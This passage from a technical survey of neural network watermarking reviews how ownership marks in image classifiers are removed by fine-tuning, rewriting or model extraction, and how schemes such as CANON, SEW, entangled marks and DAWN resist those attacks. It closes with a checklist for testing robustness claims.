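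The methods fell into three groups. Some altered each incoming image, for example by blurring or compressing it. Others modified the network, and for these the attacker had a third of the training data. The rest used all the training images to train a new network on the marked model's answers (discussed in a later section).

No scheme withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme reduced accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy by three points for entangled marks and at most two for the others. The five-point limit on accuracy loss was generous, but a three-point limit would have led to the same conclusion. Under a two-point limit, only the entangled marks on ImageNet would have survived.

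Altering the inputs seldom removed a mark, although it often lowered the score. Modifying the network was much more effective, and removed every mark on both datasets except the entangled one on ImageNet. Success depended heavily on matching the attack to the scheme. On both datasets, the two-stage attack by Shafieinejad and colleagues removed the abstract-image mark but not the marks made with noise or unrelated images. Neural Cleanse often weakened trigger sets without pushing them below the threshold.

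The 2017 scheme survived every modification attack except weight shifting, which Lukas and colleagues had designed for it. The scheme's message is carried by the average filter. The attack subtracts a fraction λ of that average from every filter, which multiplies the average by 1 − λ and shrinks the projections used to read the message. It also adds a little noise, then fine-tunes the network to restore its accuracy. The attack worked on both datasets because the network doesn't need that average to do its task. A developer who had tested only fine-tuning and pruning would have found no weakness.

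DeepSigns had a different weakness. Reordering a layer's neurons, which costs no accuracy, scrambles the activations from which the owner reads the message.

No single attack removed every mark on both datasets. The most effective was transfer learning, in which the attacker takes a network already trained for another task and trains it on the marked model's answers. Lukas and colleagues say in their summary that this removed all eleven marks on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results list DAWN as an exception. On ImageNet, the noise mark and BlackMarks survived. Combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains the network on less confident versions of the answers, removed all eleven marks on both datasets. An attacker could therefore remove a mark without knowing which scheme the owner had used.

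### Choosing settings as a game

An owner can use more triggers or a stronger embedding term, and an attacker can change the learning rate or prune more weights. A test that pairs a carefully tuned mark with a badly tuned attack will make the mark look robust, and the opposite pairing will make it look weak.

Lukas and colleagues deal with this by treating the choice of settings as a game. They run every version of the attack against every version of the mark and enter the results in a table V. The entry V[i, j] is the accuracy of the stolen model if attack j removes mark i, and 0 if the attack fails. The attacker wants a high number and the owner a low one, so the owner picks the mark for which the attacker's best result is lowest:

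min_i max_j V[i, j]

Take an invented example with a marked model that is 94% accurate:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak mark | 93% | 92% |
| Strong mark | 0 | 90% |

The owner should choose the strong mark, because the attacker can then get at most 90% instead of 93%. The attacker's best response is attack B. Neither side can do better by changing its choice alone, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium. The strong mark still fails the test because attack B removes it with a loss of four points, although it would have been judged robust if only attack A had been tried.

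The order of moves in the formula also matches practice, since the owner has to release the marked model before the attacker chooses an attack. However, the result accounts only for the attacks in the table, and adding a column for another attack can lower the owner's prospects but never improve them.

Lukas and colleagues turned their experience into guidelines for later work:

- Test on a small dataset and on one with large images and many classes, because robustness on CIFAR-10 did not imply robustness on ImageNet, or the reverse.
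- State how many images and correct labels each attack used.
- Explain how to derive the decision threshold.
- List the settings of the mark and the attack, and report the result at the equilibrium.
- Check accuracy class by class, since some marks made the network forget a whole class.
- Give the time for embedding and for each attack as a share of the original training time.

### Removal with very little data

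A third of the owner's training data is a lot for an attacker to have. Lu and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with only 1,000 correctly labelled images, or 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Their attack, Dehydra, works without knowledge of which watermarking scheme the owner used.

A marked network has memorised its triggers, so its weights contain information about them that an attacker can exploit. The attacker uses the weights to reconstruct images that the network strongly associates with each class. Some of these images resemble ordinary members of the class, while others contain features of the triggers. The attacker then trains the network to stop giving its usual answers to the images suspected of containing trigger features.

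The attack brought all ten trigger schemes below their thresholds while keeping at least 90% of the original accuracy. The table gives the results for six of them on CIFAR-10. The last column is for an attacker with no images, a case Lu and colleagues tested only on marks with one shared label.

| Mark | Labels | Accuracy before | After, with 1,000 images | After, with no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
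| Stamped pattern | One shared label | 93.8% | 93.1% | 89.8% |
| Noise | One shared label | 94.1% | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Unrelated images | One shared label | 93.7% | 92.7% | 88.8% |
| Entangled marks | One shared label | 94.0% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| Frontier stitching | Correct labels | 93.0% | 88.1% | – |
| Abstract images | Independent random labels | 93.9% | 86.0% | – |

Removing marks with a shared label reduced accuracy the least, because the attacker could work out which class the owner had chosen and concentrate on it. Removing the abstract-image mark reduced accuracy by 7.9 points. Under the five-point rule, that mark would count as having survived, as would one other of the ten. Independent random labels are therefore harder to remove, at least by this method, as well as being better evidence of copying. When the attack used 2,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-100 instead of the 1,000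 labelled ones, it failed to get the abstract-image mark below its threshold.

Scores in this paper need careful reading. Lu and colleagues follow Lukas and colleagues in rescaling each score x so that the threshold θ always becomes 50%:

S = 1 − (1 − x) / (2(1 − θ))

A negative rescaled score counts as zero. If θ is 9%, a model that matches no triggers still gets a rescaled score of 45%, so that score does not mean that almost half the mark is left.

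The same experiments show that ordinary fine-tuning can be a misleading test of whether a watermark survives. Fine-tuning with the same 1,000 images and a high learning rate left frontier stitching with a rescaled score of 99.4%, so the mark looked almost untouched, but Dehydra reduced the score to 44.3%.

Lu and colleagues also tried to defend against their own attack. They added 200 decoy triggers with one shared label to the 100 abstract images. This made the attack concentrate on the wrong class, and the mark kept a rescaled score of 95.9%. The decoys lowered the model's accuracy by about three points on average. An attacker who expected decoys could treat every class as suspicious, so this defence probably works only against someone who doesn't know about it.

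### A guarantee for small changes

In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) tried to end the cycle of new marks and new attacks by proving that a mark survives any change to the weights up to a certain size. They measured size by ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights.

The owner checks the mark by making many copies of the suspect model, adding random noise to the weights of each, and taking the median of their trigger scores. The noise has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If an attacker has moved the weights by less than ε, then

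median score after the attack ≥ score at percentile Φ(−ε/σ) before the attack

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, with σ = 1 and ε = 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.16. If 84% of the noisy copies of the original model match at least 51% of the triggers, the median for the altered model must also be at least 51%, whatever the attacker did within that distance. The guarantee works because a small shift of the weights changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly.

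To make the original scores high enough, the owner also adds noise to the weights while training the network on the triggers. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0%. For a mark made with stamped text, Bansal and colleagues could then guarantee these scores:

| Distance moved | Guaranteed trigger score |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 93% |
| 1.0 | 51% |
| 1.2 | 5% |

With σ = 1.2, the guarantee at a distance of 1.2 rose to 74%, but accuracy fell to 84.2%.

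These distances are small compared with how far fine-tuning moves the weights. One pass over the data moved them by 2.85 at a low learning rate and by 19.9 at a rate ten times higher. An attacker would leave the guaranteed region within about a third of a pass in the first case and a twentieth in the second.

Even a better method couldn't extend a guarantee based on distance alone far enough to cover every useful copy, because the guarantee would also have to cover every ruined network within that distance. Bansal and colleagues found that moving the weights by 1.8 in the most damaging direction they could find reduced the network's accuracy to 8.4%, no better than guessing. They conclude that guarantees beyond that distance would be meaningless, and that theirs are substantial by comparison. But fine-tuning can move the weights ten times as far in a harmless direction and leave a useful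 model. Distance is also a poor measure of damage, since reordering the neurons can move the weights a long way without changing any of the network's answers.

The guarantee also covers only the check with noisy copies, which requires the weights. After 50 passes of fine-tuning at the higher rate, that check still gave 100% on CIFAR-10, far beyond what the proof guaranteed. Ordinary queries gave 10.9%, about the same as guessing. On CIFAR-100, both checks gave 0%. When Bansal and colleagues trained the network on the original model's answers with an added penalty on the weights, the noisy check gave 0% on all three datasets they used.

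In some other tests, even an ordinary stamped mark survived well. Bansal and colleagues had difficulty removing it as completely as Shafieinejad and colleagues had described, and they couldn't tell why because the earlier team had not released its code.

### Making the trigger more exact

*SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weakness that Dehydra exploits. A network trained to respond to a stamped pattern also responds to many rough approximations of it, so an attacker who reconstructs any of them can use it to remove the mark.

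One remedy is to train the network on near misses. The owner stamps 100 images with a random 6 × 6 pixel patch and gives them the chosen label. The owner also adds noise to copies of the stamped images and trains the network to give these near misses their correct labels. The training process adjusts the amount of noise, because too little would teach the network to ignore the real trigger and too much would have no effect on the near misses.

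Qiu and colleagues measure the result by increasing the noise on a trigger until the chosen label is no more likely than the next best one. On CIFAR-10, this took noise with a standard deviation of 0.357 before the extra training and 0.036 after it. The marked network was 92.8% accurate, compared with 93.2% for an unmarked one. The next table shows the share of triggers that still worked after three attacks that try to reconstruct the trigger or remove backdoors.

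| Attack | Same patch without near misses | SEW | Accuracy of the SEW model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehydra | 2.7% | 98.7% | 92.2% |
| MOTH | 7.7% | 97.7% | 90.7% |
| FeatureRE | 8.0% | 98.3% | 91.7% |

Both versions used the same patch and the same ordinary training, so the near misses very probably caused the improvement. Neural Cleanse also failed to recover a useful pattern, and fine-tuning and fine-pruning weakened the mark only at settings that badly damaged the network.

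This is strong evidence of robustness to existing attacks of this type, but Qiu and colleagues ran the attacks at their default settings. None of the three in the table lowered the SEW model's accuracy by more than about two points, so a more aggressive version could have gone further and stayed within a five-point allowance. In the same tests, an older scheme called exponential weighting kept 88.7% of its triggers against Dehydra, although Lu and colleagues had removed it from a different type of network with a 4.7-point loss of accuracy. The difference may come from the networks or from the strength of the attack.

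The only test aimed specifically at SEW added noise to incoming images to try to disrupt the exact trigger. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 cut the trigger score to 15%, but it also cut ordinary accuracy from 93.0% to 62.6%, so a thief would gain little. Qiu and colleagues did not test a removal attack designed around the near misses. They also excluded copies trained on the model's outputs, reasoning that a thief who already has the weights has easier options.

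### A minimal test

An owner who wants to claim that a mark is robust should do at least the following:

1. Fix the decision threshold and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before running any attack.
2. Mark several networks with different keys, on at least two datasets, and train unmarked networks for comparison.
3. State what the attacker knows and has: the weights, the scheme but not the key, a given number of images with and without labels, and a given share of the original computing time.
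4. Run all four kinds of fine-tuning at several learning rates, prune and quantise the network to several levels, and overwrite the mark with a new key. Increase the strength of each change until the model loses more accuracy than the limit allows.
5. For a trigger set, run current backdoor-removal tools and at least one attack that reconstructs triggers from the weights.
6. Ask someone who knows the scheme in detail to design an attack on it, and give that person time to tune it.
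7. Combine the most damaging attacks.
8. Put the unmarked networks through the same changes, to make sure that the changes don't raise their scores above the threshold.
9. Report the accuracy and the mark's score for every run, and base the claim on the worst result within the limit.

Developers leave out step 6 most often. *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* describes triggers made by joining or blending two training images, and argues that removing the mark would inevitably harm the model. In tests on CIFAR-10, the mark kept a perfect score after fine-tuning, after overwriting, and after pruning of 80% of the weights. But none of these general-purpose changes targets blended images. The pruning result is the least surprising, because the owner masks random weights during training, which imitates pruning. The tests support the claim that the mark survives routine changes,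 but they don't show that removing it must damage the model.

Another common fault is testing with weak attack settings. Depending on the learning rate, "the mark survived fine-tuning" could describe a change of 3 or of 20 in the distance that Bansal and colleagues measured. A developer who tests only settings that don't reduce the model's accuracy won't learn what a thief could achieve by accepting a loss of two or three percentage points.

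Some claims of survival give a trigger score without its threshold, which makes the score hard to interpret. A score of 40% would be overwhelming evidence with 100 triggers labelled at random from ten classes, but worthless for frontier stitching on CIFAR-10. Bansal and colleagues observed that the score can also swing widely from one pass of fine-tuning to the next, so a single figure from the end of an attack may be unusually high or low.

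## Testing survival when the network is rewritten

Fine-tuning and pruning change a network's answers, so a thief who uses them risks losing accuracy. But many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers, and a thief can switch from one set to another without training data or loss of accuracy. If the mark is in the weights or activations, the verifier will then read the wrong numbers.

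### A network with two hidden neurons

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h₁ + h₂

ReLU is a common non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons give 3 and 2, and the output is 8.

Suppose the owner projects the four incoming weights, in order, onto the secret row (−1, −1, 1, −1) and reads one bit from the sign of the result, as in the 2017 scheme.

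| Rewrite | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for (1, 1) | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) and (3, −1) | 2 and 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Swap the neurons | (3, −1) and (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 8 | −3 |
| Scale the first neuron by 10 | (10, 20) and (3, −1) | 0.2 and 1 | 8 | −26 |

Both rewrites flip the bit without changing the network's output for any input. Scaling preserves the output because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, so dividing the outgoing weight by c cancels the change. Scaling the whole layer by one factor would not flip the sign of the projection, so the thief picks a different factor for each neuron.

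Averaging the filters, as Uchida and colleagues do, protects the mark only against reordering within the marked layer. If the thief reorders the filters in the previous layer, the inputs to the marked layer change order, and so do the averages. With 64 filters there are about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, far too many for a verifier to try.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HufuNet*, described both rewrites and a third that adds channels (a channel is the output of one filter). They pointed out that a thief needs no training or data for any of the three. Their scheme hides half of a small second network in the model, and the owner keeps the other half. They report that this mark survived all three rewrites.

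### Putting the neurons back in order

Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, tested reordering on four schemes, including Uchida's and Fan and colleagues' passports. Reordering alone made every verification fail for all four. (This is not the Li who wrote the survey.)

Their remedy is to recognise each neuron by how it responds to secret inputs. The owner gives every neuron in the marked layer its own 160-bit code and prepares 160 inputs. The owner then freezes the network's weights and adjusts each input until every neuron's output is close to 0 or 2.5, depending on that neuron's code. To check a suspect model, the owner runs the inputs, matches each neuron to the nearest code and puts the neurons back in order before reading the mark.

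On ResNet-18, this raised the success rate of verification after reordering from zero to between 95% and 99%. If the thief also fine-tuned the network, the best version of the method succeeded 75% to 90% of the time, and with pruning it succeeded 74% to 84% of the time.

Li and colleagues say the codes can tolerate up to 40% wrong bits, but their formula gives only an upper limit, which no set of 64 codes of 160 bits can reach. At least one pair of codes in such a set must differ in 81 or fewer places, so the method can guarantee the right match only up to 40 wrong bits, or 25%. The method also assumes that the layer still has its original number of neurons.

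### Adding neurons that have no effect

Yan, Pan and colleagues attacked that assumption in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. They add "dummy" neurons that leave every output unchanged, and they construct them in three ways:

- **Zero:** the new neuron's incoming or outgoing weights are all zero.
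- **Clique:** several new neurons have the same incoming weights, and their outgoing weights add up to zero. In the small network, the thief could add two neurons with incoming weights (4, 1) and outgoing weights 7 and −7.
- **Split:** several neurons replace an existing one. They share its incoming weights, and their outgoing weights add up to the original. The first neuron's outgoing weight of 2 could become 5 and −3.

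A verifier can easily spot weights that are all zero. The other two kinds are harder to find, especially after the thief scales them, shuffles them among the real neurons and enlarges the filters. The thief doesn't need to know which scheme the owner used or which layer carries the mark.

Yan and colleagues tested nine schemes. Five mark the weights (including Uchida's and RIGA), two mark the activations (including DeepSigns) and two use passports. The models included image classifiers, an image generator and a model that writes captions. The models all performed exactly as well after the attack as before. The classifier with Uchida's mark, for instance, stayed at 91.55%.

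Eight of the nine verifiers could not run because the secret key no longer fitted the size of the layer. This is partly a programming fault, so the team made the test fairer by deleting the neurons with the smallest weights until each layer had its expected size. Even with this correction, adding less than 5% more neurons removed most of the marks. A scheme that hides a QR code in the pattern of pruned weights survived best once the sizes matched.

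The team also tried a defence that works from the first layer to the last. It rescales each neuron's incoming weights to a standard length, merges neurons whose weights then match, and deletes any whose combined outgoing weights are zero. This removed all the dummy neurons but did not restore the marks. Adjusted for each scheme's threshold, the error rates correspond to between 38% and 53% of bits being wrong, about what guessing would give (50%). The verifier had no way to know each neuron's original scale. Yan and colleagues argued that an owner who still had the original model could use it to restore the order and scale, but they left better methods to later work.

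### CANON

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, presented such a method, called CANON. (This is a different Jiang from the one who developed ArmSSL.)

1. CANON feeds test inputs to the suspect network and records when each channel is active and how strongly.
2. It groups channels that are active on the same inputs and whose strengths stay in a fixed ratio. These are likely to be duplicates.
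3. For each group, it adds up the outgoing weights, allowing for the ratios. If the total is close to zero in every later layer that uses the group, CANON deletes the group. Otherwise it merges the group into one channel.
4. It adjusts all the later layers to match, so the network's answers stay the same.

Step 4 is harder in modern classifiers than in a simple chain of layers. ResNet-18 adds the outputs of different layers, so their channels have to line up. Other networks join outputs end to end, and one layer may feed many others. CANON tracks all these connections.

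Jiang and colleagues tested CANON on the same nine schemes in four types of convolutional network, mostly with handwritten digits. They also tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They report 100% recovery in every test, with no loss of accuracy. Most runs took well under a minute, and CANON made no structural changes to marked models that nobody had attacked.

That figure depends on having the original model. After CANON removes the dummy neurons, a further step matches each filter in the marked layers to its counterpart in the owner's clean copy, allowing for differences in order and scale. The next table shows the share of message bits read correctly from ResNet-18 with and without this step, after an attack that combined all three kinds of dummy neuron with reordering and scaling.

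| Scheme | After the attack | After CANON, without the original | After CANON, matched to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | 45% | 60% | 100% |
| Greedy residuals (marks the weights) | 57% | 50% | 100% |
| DeepSigns | 48% | 50% | 100% |
| Passports (Fan and colleagues) | 41% | 61% | 100% |
| RIGA | 45% | 99% | 98% |

Without the original, eight of the nine schemes stayed near 50%. The paper includes hundreds of such scores, so chance alone would produce a few around 60%. When the attacker added dummy neurons but didn't reorder or scale anything, CANON often recovered Uchida's mark perfectly without the original. This suggests CANON removes the dummy neurons reliably but can't restore the lost order and scale.

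RIGA is the exception, perhaps because its trained reader has learned to tolerate reordering. But as with DICTION, a trained reader might also find the message in unrelated networks, and Jiang and colleagues don't report testing for this.

An owner will normally have kept the original network, so needing it is no great burden, but it weakens the case for the watermark. In the sensitivity tests on ResNet-18, the recovered filters matched the original's with an error of 0.0000. A match this close between two large networks would be strong evidence of copying even if neither carried a mark.

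CANON also has a narrower scope than the paper's title suggests. It handles batch normalisation but doesn't carry changes to the channels across attention or layer normalisation. Both are central to most language models, so the results provide little evidence about such models.

The tests also cover only rewrites that preserve the network's outputs. A thief could add split neurons and then fine-tune the network. The duplicates have different outgoing weights, so training would change them in different ways, and CANON might no longer detect them as duplicates.

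CANON counters only one family of rewrites. *DeepEclipse* (Pegoraro, Segna and colleagues, 2024) instead splits a layer into two new layers with different shapes, after which white-box marks also could be read no better than by guessing. The method has two versions, neither of which needs data or training. The basic version doesn't change the network's outputs. The stronger version, meant for a verifier who tries to undo the changes, lowered accuracy by at most 4%.

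### Designing a mark that survives rewriting

One solution is to mark a quantity that these rewrites can't change. In the small network, the owner could multiply each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and add up the results:

2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (3, −1) = (5, 3)

Swapping the neurons only changes the order of the sum. Scaling the first neuron gives 0.2 × (10, 20), which is still (2, 4). Splitting it gives 5 × (1, 2) − 3 × (1, 2), which is also (2, 4). The two clique neurons add 7 × (4, 1) − 7 × (4, 1), which is (0, 0), so the total is (5, 3) in every case.

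For whole layers, this sum is the product of two weight matrices. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 scheme that hides its message in such products and a 2024 scheme that measures the similarity between the features of different layers.

Li and colleagues objected that a watermark reader that ignores the order of neurons loses information and doesn't fit existing schemes. The loss need not be serious. If three successive layers have 64 neurons each, multiplying the two weight matrices between them reduces 8,192 weights to 4,096 numbers, which should leave ample room for a 256-bit message. A harder problem is that the verifier has to know which matrices to multiply, and a thief can obscure that by splitting layers.

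Tang and colleagues hide their message in the frequency components of filters, which describe how strongly a filter responds to coarse and fine patterns. They prove that scaling a filter multiplies its components by the same factor, and that reordering filters reorders the components in the same way. These changes are predictable, but the verifier still has to find the right order. The proofs don't cover added neurons.

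The other solution is to convert the network to a standard form before embedding the mark and again before reading it. The owner could scale every neuron's incoming weights to length 1, merge duplicate neurons, delete those with no effect and sort the rest by a fixed rule. The defence by Yan and colleagues did much of this, but only at verification. It could not restore the marks because their owners had embedded them in weights that had a different order and scale. If the owner had embedded the mark in the standard form, the verifier would not need the original model.

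Sorting is the fragile step, because fine-tuning can swap the order of two similar neurons. Li and colleagues use prepared inputs that can tolerate some change, but their results show that these inputs don't always work after fine-tuning.

To test a white-box mark, a developer should reorder the neurons, scale each by a different factor, add all three kinds of dummy neuron and split some layers. The developer should then confirm that the network's answers haven't changed and run the verifier with and without access to the original model. The developer should also repeat the test, this time fine-tuning the network after rewriting it. A paper that reports only the result with the original model has not shown that the mark itself can be read.

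### Why marks in the answers are unaffected

Lukas and colleagues classify marks by whether they are in the network's parameters or its behaviour. A trigger set is in the behaviour. A rewrite that preserves the network's answer to every input also preserves its answers to the triggers, so the watermark accuracy stays the same, except in rare cases where a rounding error changes a borderline answer. A thief therefore has to change the network's behaviour to remove a trigger set.

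## Testing survival in copies trained on the model's answers

In model extraction, a thief sends ordinary inputs to the marked model, records its answers and trains a new network to reproduce them. This can get rid of the triggers even if the thief doesn't know what they are, because the new network is never trained on them. The thief doesn't need labeled data, since the model's answers serve as labels, and can query the model through a paid account instead of obtaining a leaked file.

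The common way to copy a marked model from its answers is distillation, which trains the copy on the model's probabilities for every class. These probabilities carry more information than the top label alone.

### What reaches the copy

The copy contains none of the marked model's weights, so a mark in the weights or activations is lost. When Lukas and colleagues trained new networks on the answers of marked ones, marks embedded with the Uchida, DeepMarks and DeepSigns methods disappeared on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

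A model's responses to its trigger set are part of its behaviour, so a copy could learn them, but only if the copier's queries reveal them. Someone who wants a classifier for animals and vehicles sends photographs of animals and vehicles, and the answers don't show that the marked model labels an abstract image "automobile". Poursiami and colleagues give this explanation for their own marks, which survived further training of the marked model but did not pass to new copies trained on its labels. Survival under fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of survival under extraction. In tests by Lukas and colleagues, training a copy from scratch also removed the abstract-image mark and all three marks by Zhang and colleagues on both datasets.

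The copier's choice of images can affect whether a mark survives. Lukas and colleagues also tried Knockoff Nets, which queries the model with images from another domain, here the large public collection Open Images. On CIFAR-10, almost all the marks survived. One plausible reason is that a broad mixture of unrelated pictures comes closer to the triggers than ordinary photographs do. On ImageNet, the method didn't produce an accurate copy.

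Liu and colleagues got a different result for the abstract images. When they made copies by extraction to set their strict threshold, even the lowest-scoring copy matched 48% of the labels. Testers who report whether a mark survives extraction therefore need to describe how they made the copy. *ComMark* lists several kinds of copier that a test can cover: one who starts with a few images and generates more, one who sees only labels, one who uses a different network structure, and one who uses a different dataset.

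### Entangling the mark with the ordinary task

In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and Papernot (2020) tried to design a watermark that a copy would learn from the model's answers to ordinary queries. If the network recognises triggers with the same internal features it uses for ordinary images, a copy that learns those features should learn the triggers' label too.

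The triggers are the stamped photographs described earlier, taken from one class but labelled as a similar one. Training alternates between these and ordinary photographs. An extra term in the loss encourages the network to mix the activations of the stamped photographs with those of genuine members of the class on their label. This term uses the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how well separated two groups of points are:

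SNNL = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ Σ_(j≠i, same group) exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/T) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖²/T) ]

Each x_i is the list of activations for one of N images. The fraction compares how close the image is to its own group with how close it is to all the other images. The temperature T sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. If an image's close neighbours all belong to its own group, the fraction is near 1 and its logarithm is near 0.

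Suppose each image has a single activation and T is 1. If two stamped images lie at 0 and 1 and two genuine ones at 10 and 11, the loss is almost exactly 0. If the stamped images lie at 0 and 2 and the genuine ones at 1 and 3, every image's nearest neighbour is from the other group, and the loss rises to about 3.4. The owner wants this mixture, so the training loss subtracts the SNNL of each layer l:

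E = E₀ − κ Σ_l SNNL_l

The factor κ sets the strength of the entanglement. Jia and colleagues compared the result with an ordinary backdoor without entanglement. The table shows the share of triggers for which an extracted copy gave the chosen label, and how much accuracy the original model lost through entanglement.

| Task | Ordinary backdoor, in the copy | Entangled mark, in the copy | Accuracy lost (points) |
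|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 66% | 0.1 |
| Pictures of clothing | 9% | 58% | 0.2 |
| Pictures of clothing, larger network | 6% | 25% | 3.3 |
| Spoken commands | 4% | 42% | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8% | 19% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8% | 22% | 0.3 |

Entangling helped in every test, though much less on the harder image tasks. On CIFAR-10, the mark was weak even in the original model, which gave the chosen label for only about 26% of the triggers. The accuracy loss averaged 0.8 points but was 3.3 points for one network.

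Jia and colleagues report that an owner could claim ownership of a copy with at least 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. That corresponds to a 5% false-match rate, which is too lax for an accusation. The binomial formula can't support a stricter claim because all the triggers have the same label.

### Planting false answers

In *DAWN* (Szyller, Atli and colleagues, 2019), the copier embeds the mark. The method leaves the model unmarked and puts a program in front of it that replaces under 0.5% of its answers with false labels. Anyone who trains a network on the answers also trains it on the false ones, and a large network can memorise them.

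The program uses a secret key to decide which answers to falsify and which false label to give. The same image always gets the same answer, so repeating a query doesn't reveal which answers are false. The program also tries to recognise slightly altered versions of an image and give them all the same answer, by comparing the activations they produce inside the model.

The owner records the falsified answers each customer receives as that customer's trigger set, and a match identifies whose queries the copier used. The owner also registers a dated commitment to each set. Liu and colleagues note that most other schemes don't explicitly require this.

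The false labels are strong evidence because an independent model that is 94% accurate will usually label an ordinary photograph correctly and so seldom match a false label. Szyller and colleagues report that the owner can demonstrate ownership with a chance of error below 1 in 2^64.

DAWN also gives honest customers some deliberately wrong answers, because the service can't tell them from copiers. Szyller and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at between 0.03% and 0.5%. At the upper end, a customer who sends 100,000 images receives about 500 such answers. Ordinary errors tend to fall on difficult images, where a customer might check the answer by hand, but DAWN can return a wrong answer for a clear image. That may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but it would be hard to defend for medical scans.

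The rate of false answers also limits the evidence against a copier who needs few queries. At a rate of 0.5%, a copier who sends 5,000 images receives about 25 false labels. If there are ten classes and each false label is drawn at random from the other nine, the owner would need 13 matches out of 25 to bring the false-match rate below one in a million, however the suspect model behaves. A higher rate of false answers would provide more triggers but give every customer more errors.

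DAWN offers no protection against a thief who steals the weights, because the false answers come from the program and not from the model.

### How both replies fared

Lukas and colleagues tested both schemes against several ways of training a copy. The table shows where the attack failed, usually because the mark stayed above its threshold. An attack also failed if the copy lost more than five points of accuracy.

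| How the copier trained the new network | Entangled marks survived | DAWN survived |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, same structure | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | CIFAR-10 only |
| From scratch, different structure | ImageNet only | CIFAR-10 only |
| Transfer learning | Neither | CIFAR-10 only |
| From scratch, on averaged answers | Not tested | Neither |

The first row supports the main claim by Jia and colleagues, since entangled marks passed to copies when ordinary backdoors did not. But on CIFAR-10, a copier could lose the mark just by choosing a different type of network.

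Transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained for another task, removed the entangled mark on both datasets. Lukas and colleagues suggest that this mark is stored in low-level features, such as edges and textures. A copy trained from scratch has to learn these features from the marked model's answers, while a pre-trained network already has its own. This explanation fits the results, but Lukas and colleagues didn't test it separately.

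Smooth retraining is an attack designed to defeat DAWN. The copier crops or flips each image in several ways, sends all the versions and averages the answers. If one of five versions of a cat comes back as "lorry" and the other four as "cat", the average is still 80% "cat", and the copy learns the right label. DAWN's check for similar images was meant to give all five versions the same false label, but it evidently missed too many of them. The attack requires several times as many queries, which costs the copier more and makes the copying easier to notice.

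On ImageNet, even ordinary retraining removed DAWN's mark, possibly because a network learning from more than a million images has less spare capacity to memorise the false labels.

### What copying costs

A copier's main requirement is data. On CIFAR-10, where the marked models were about 94% accurate, Lukas and colleagues needed about 20,000 unlabelled images to train a successful copy from scratch, but only about 5,000, a tenth of the original training set, with transfer learning. On ImageNet, where the marked models were about 75% accurate, both methods needed at least 500,000 images, nearly 40% of the original set. Transfer learning lost its data advantage once the copier had more than about 250,000 images.

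The images had to resemble the owner's, so this requirement mainly protects models trained on rare data. But these figures are for accuracy. To test the marks themselves, Lukas and colleagues gave the copier the entire training set without its labels, which is more data than most copiers would have.

Computing time was a smaller obstacle. On CIFAR-10, transfer learning took about 40% of the hour needed to train the original model. On ImageNet, it took 23 hours on one rented processor, compared with 100 hours for the original, and cost about $10 instead of $43. These figures exclude the images, the service's charges for queries and the work that went into the pre-trained network, which a copier can often download for free.

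An owner who runs the model as a service can see half a million queries come in. But someone copying the model can spread them over several accounts, and some honest customers send that many too.

### Recent schemes

*T2S* (2026) makes the extraction test part of training. The owner trains a simulated stolen model on the marked model's answers and measures its loss on the triggers. The owner then adjusts the marked model to lower that loss, so that the next copy learns the triggers better. The paper reports that this helps the mark survive both extraction and later attempts to remove it from the copy.

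The mark may pass only to copies that resemble the simulated one. An owner who simulates a copy by training a network from scratch still has to test copies that use transfer learning, a different structure or averaged answers. The final test should also exclude the simulated copy.

A copier can also extract a copy and then run a removal attack on it. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) argues that earlier schemes neglected this sequence. Many of them, including entangled marks, use altered versions of ordinary images as triggers, so the network has to draw a boundary between each original and its altered version. The paper presents an attack that exploits these boundaries and reports that the attack reduced the success of existing marks by at least 88.79%.

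Its own scheme avoids such boundaries by creating an artificial class from images outside the model's ordinary domain. The mark's success rate stayed at or above 70.15% in extracted copies that had also been through the new attack. This is an encouraging result on a harder test than extraction alone. The mark's value as evidence depends on how often unmarked models give the same answers, since they may also group unfamiliar images together. The mark also needs testing against other teams' attacks, because the same team designed both the mark and the attack.

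For encoders, which return a list of numbers instead of a label, an owner can put the signal in every answer. Jiang and colleagues' ArmSSL paper describes a scheme by Dziedzic and others that trains the encoder on a private extra task, such as working out how far an image has been rotated. The lists of numbers then contain information about rotation, and a copy trained to reproduce them should inherit it. The owner needs to see the copy's lists to check for this information, so the test fails if the suspect uses the encoder inside a classifier and returns only the classifier's answers.

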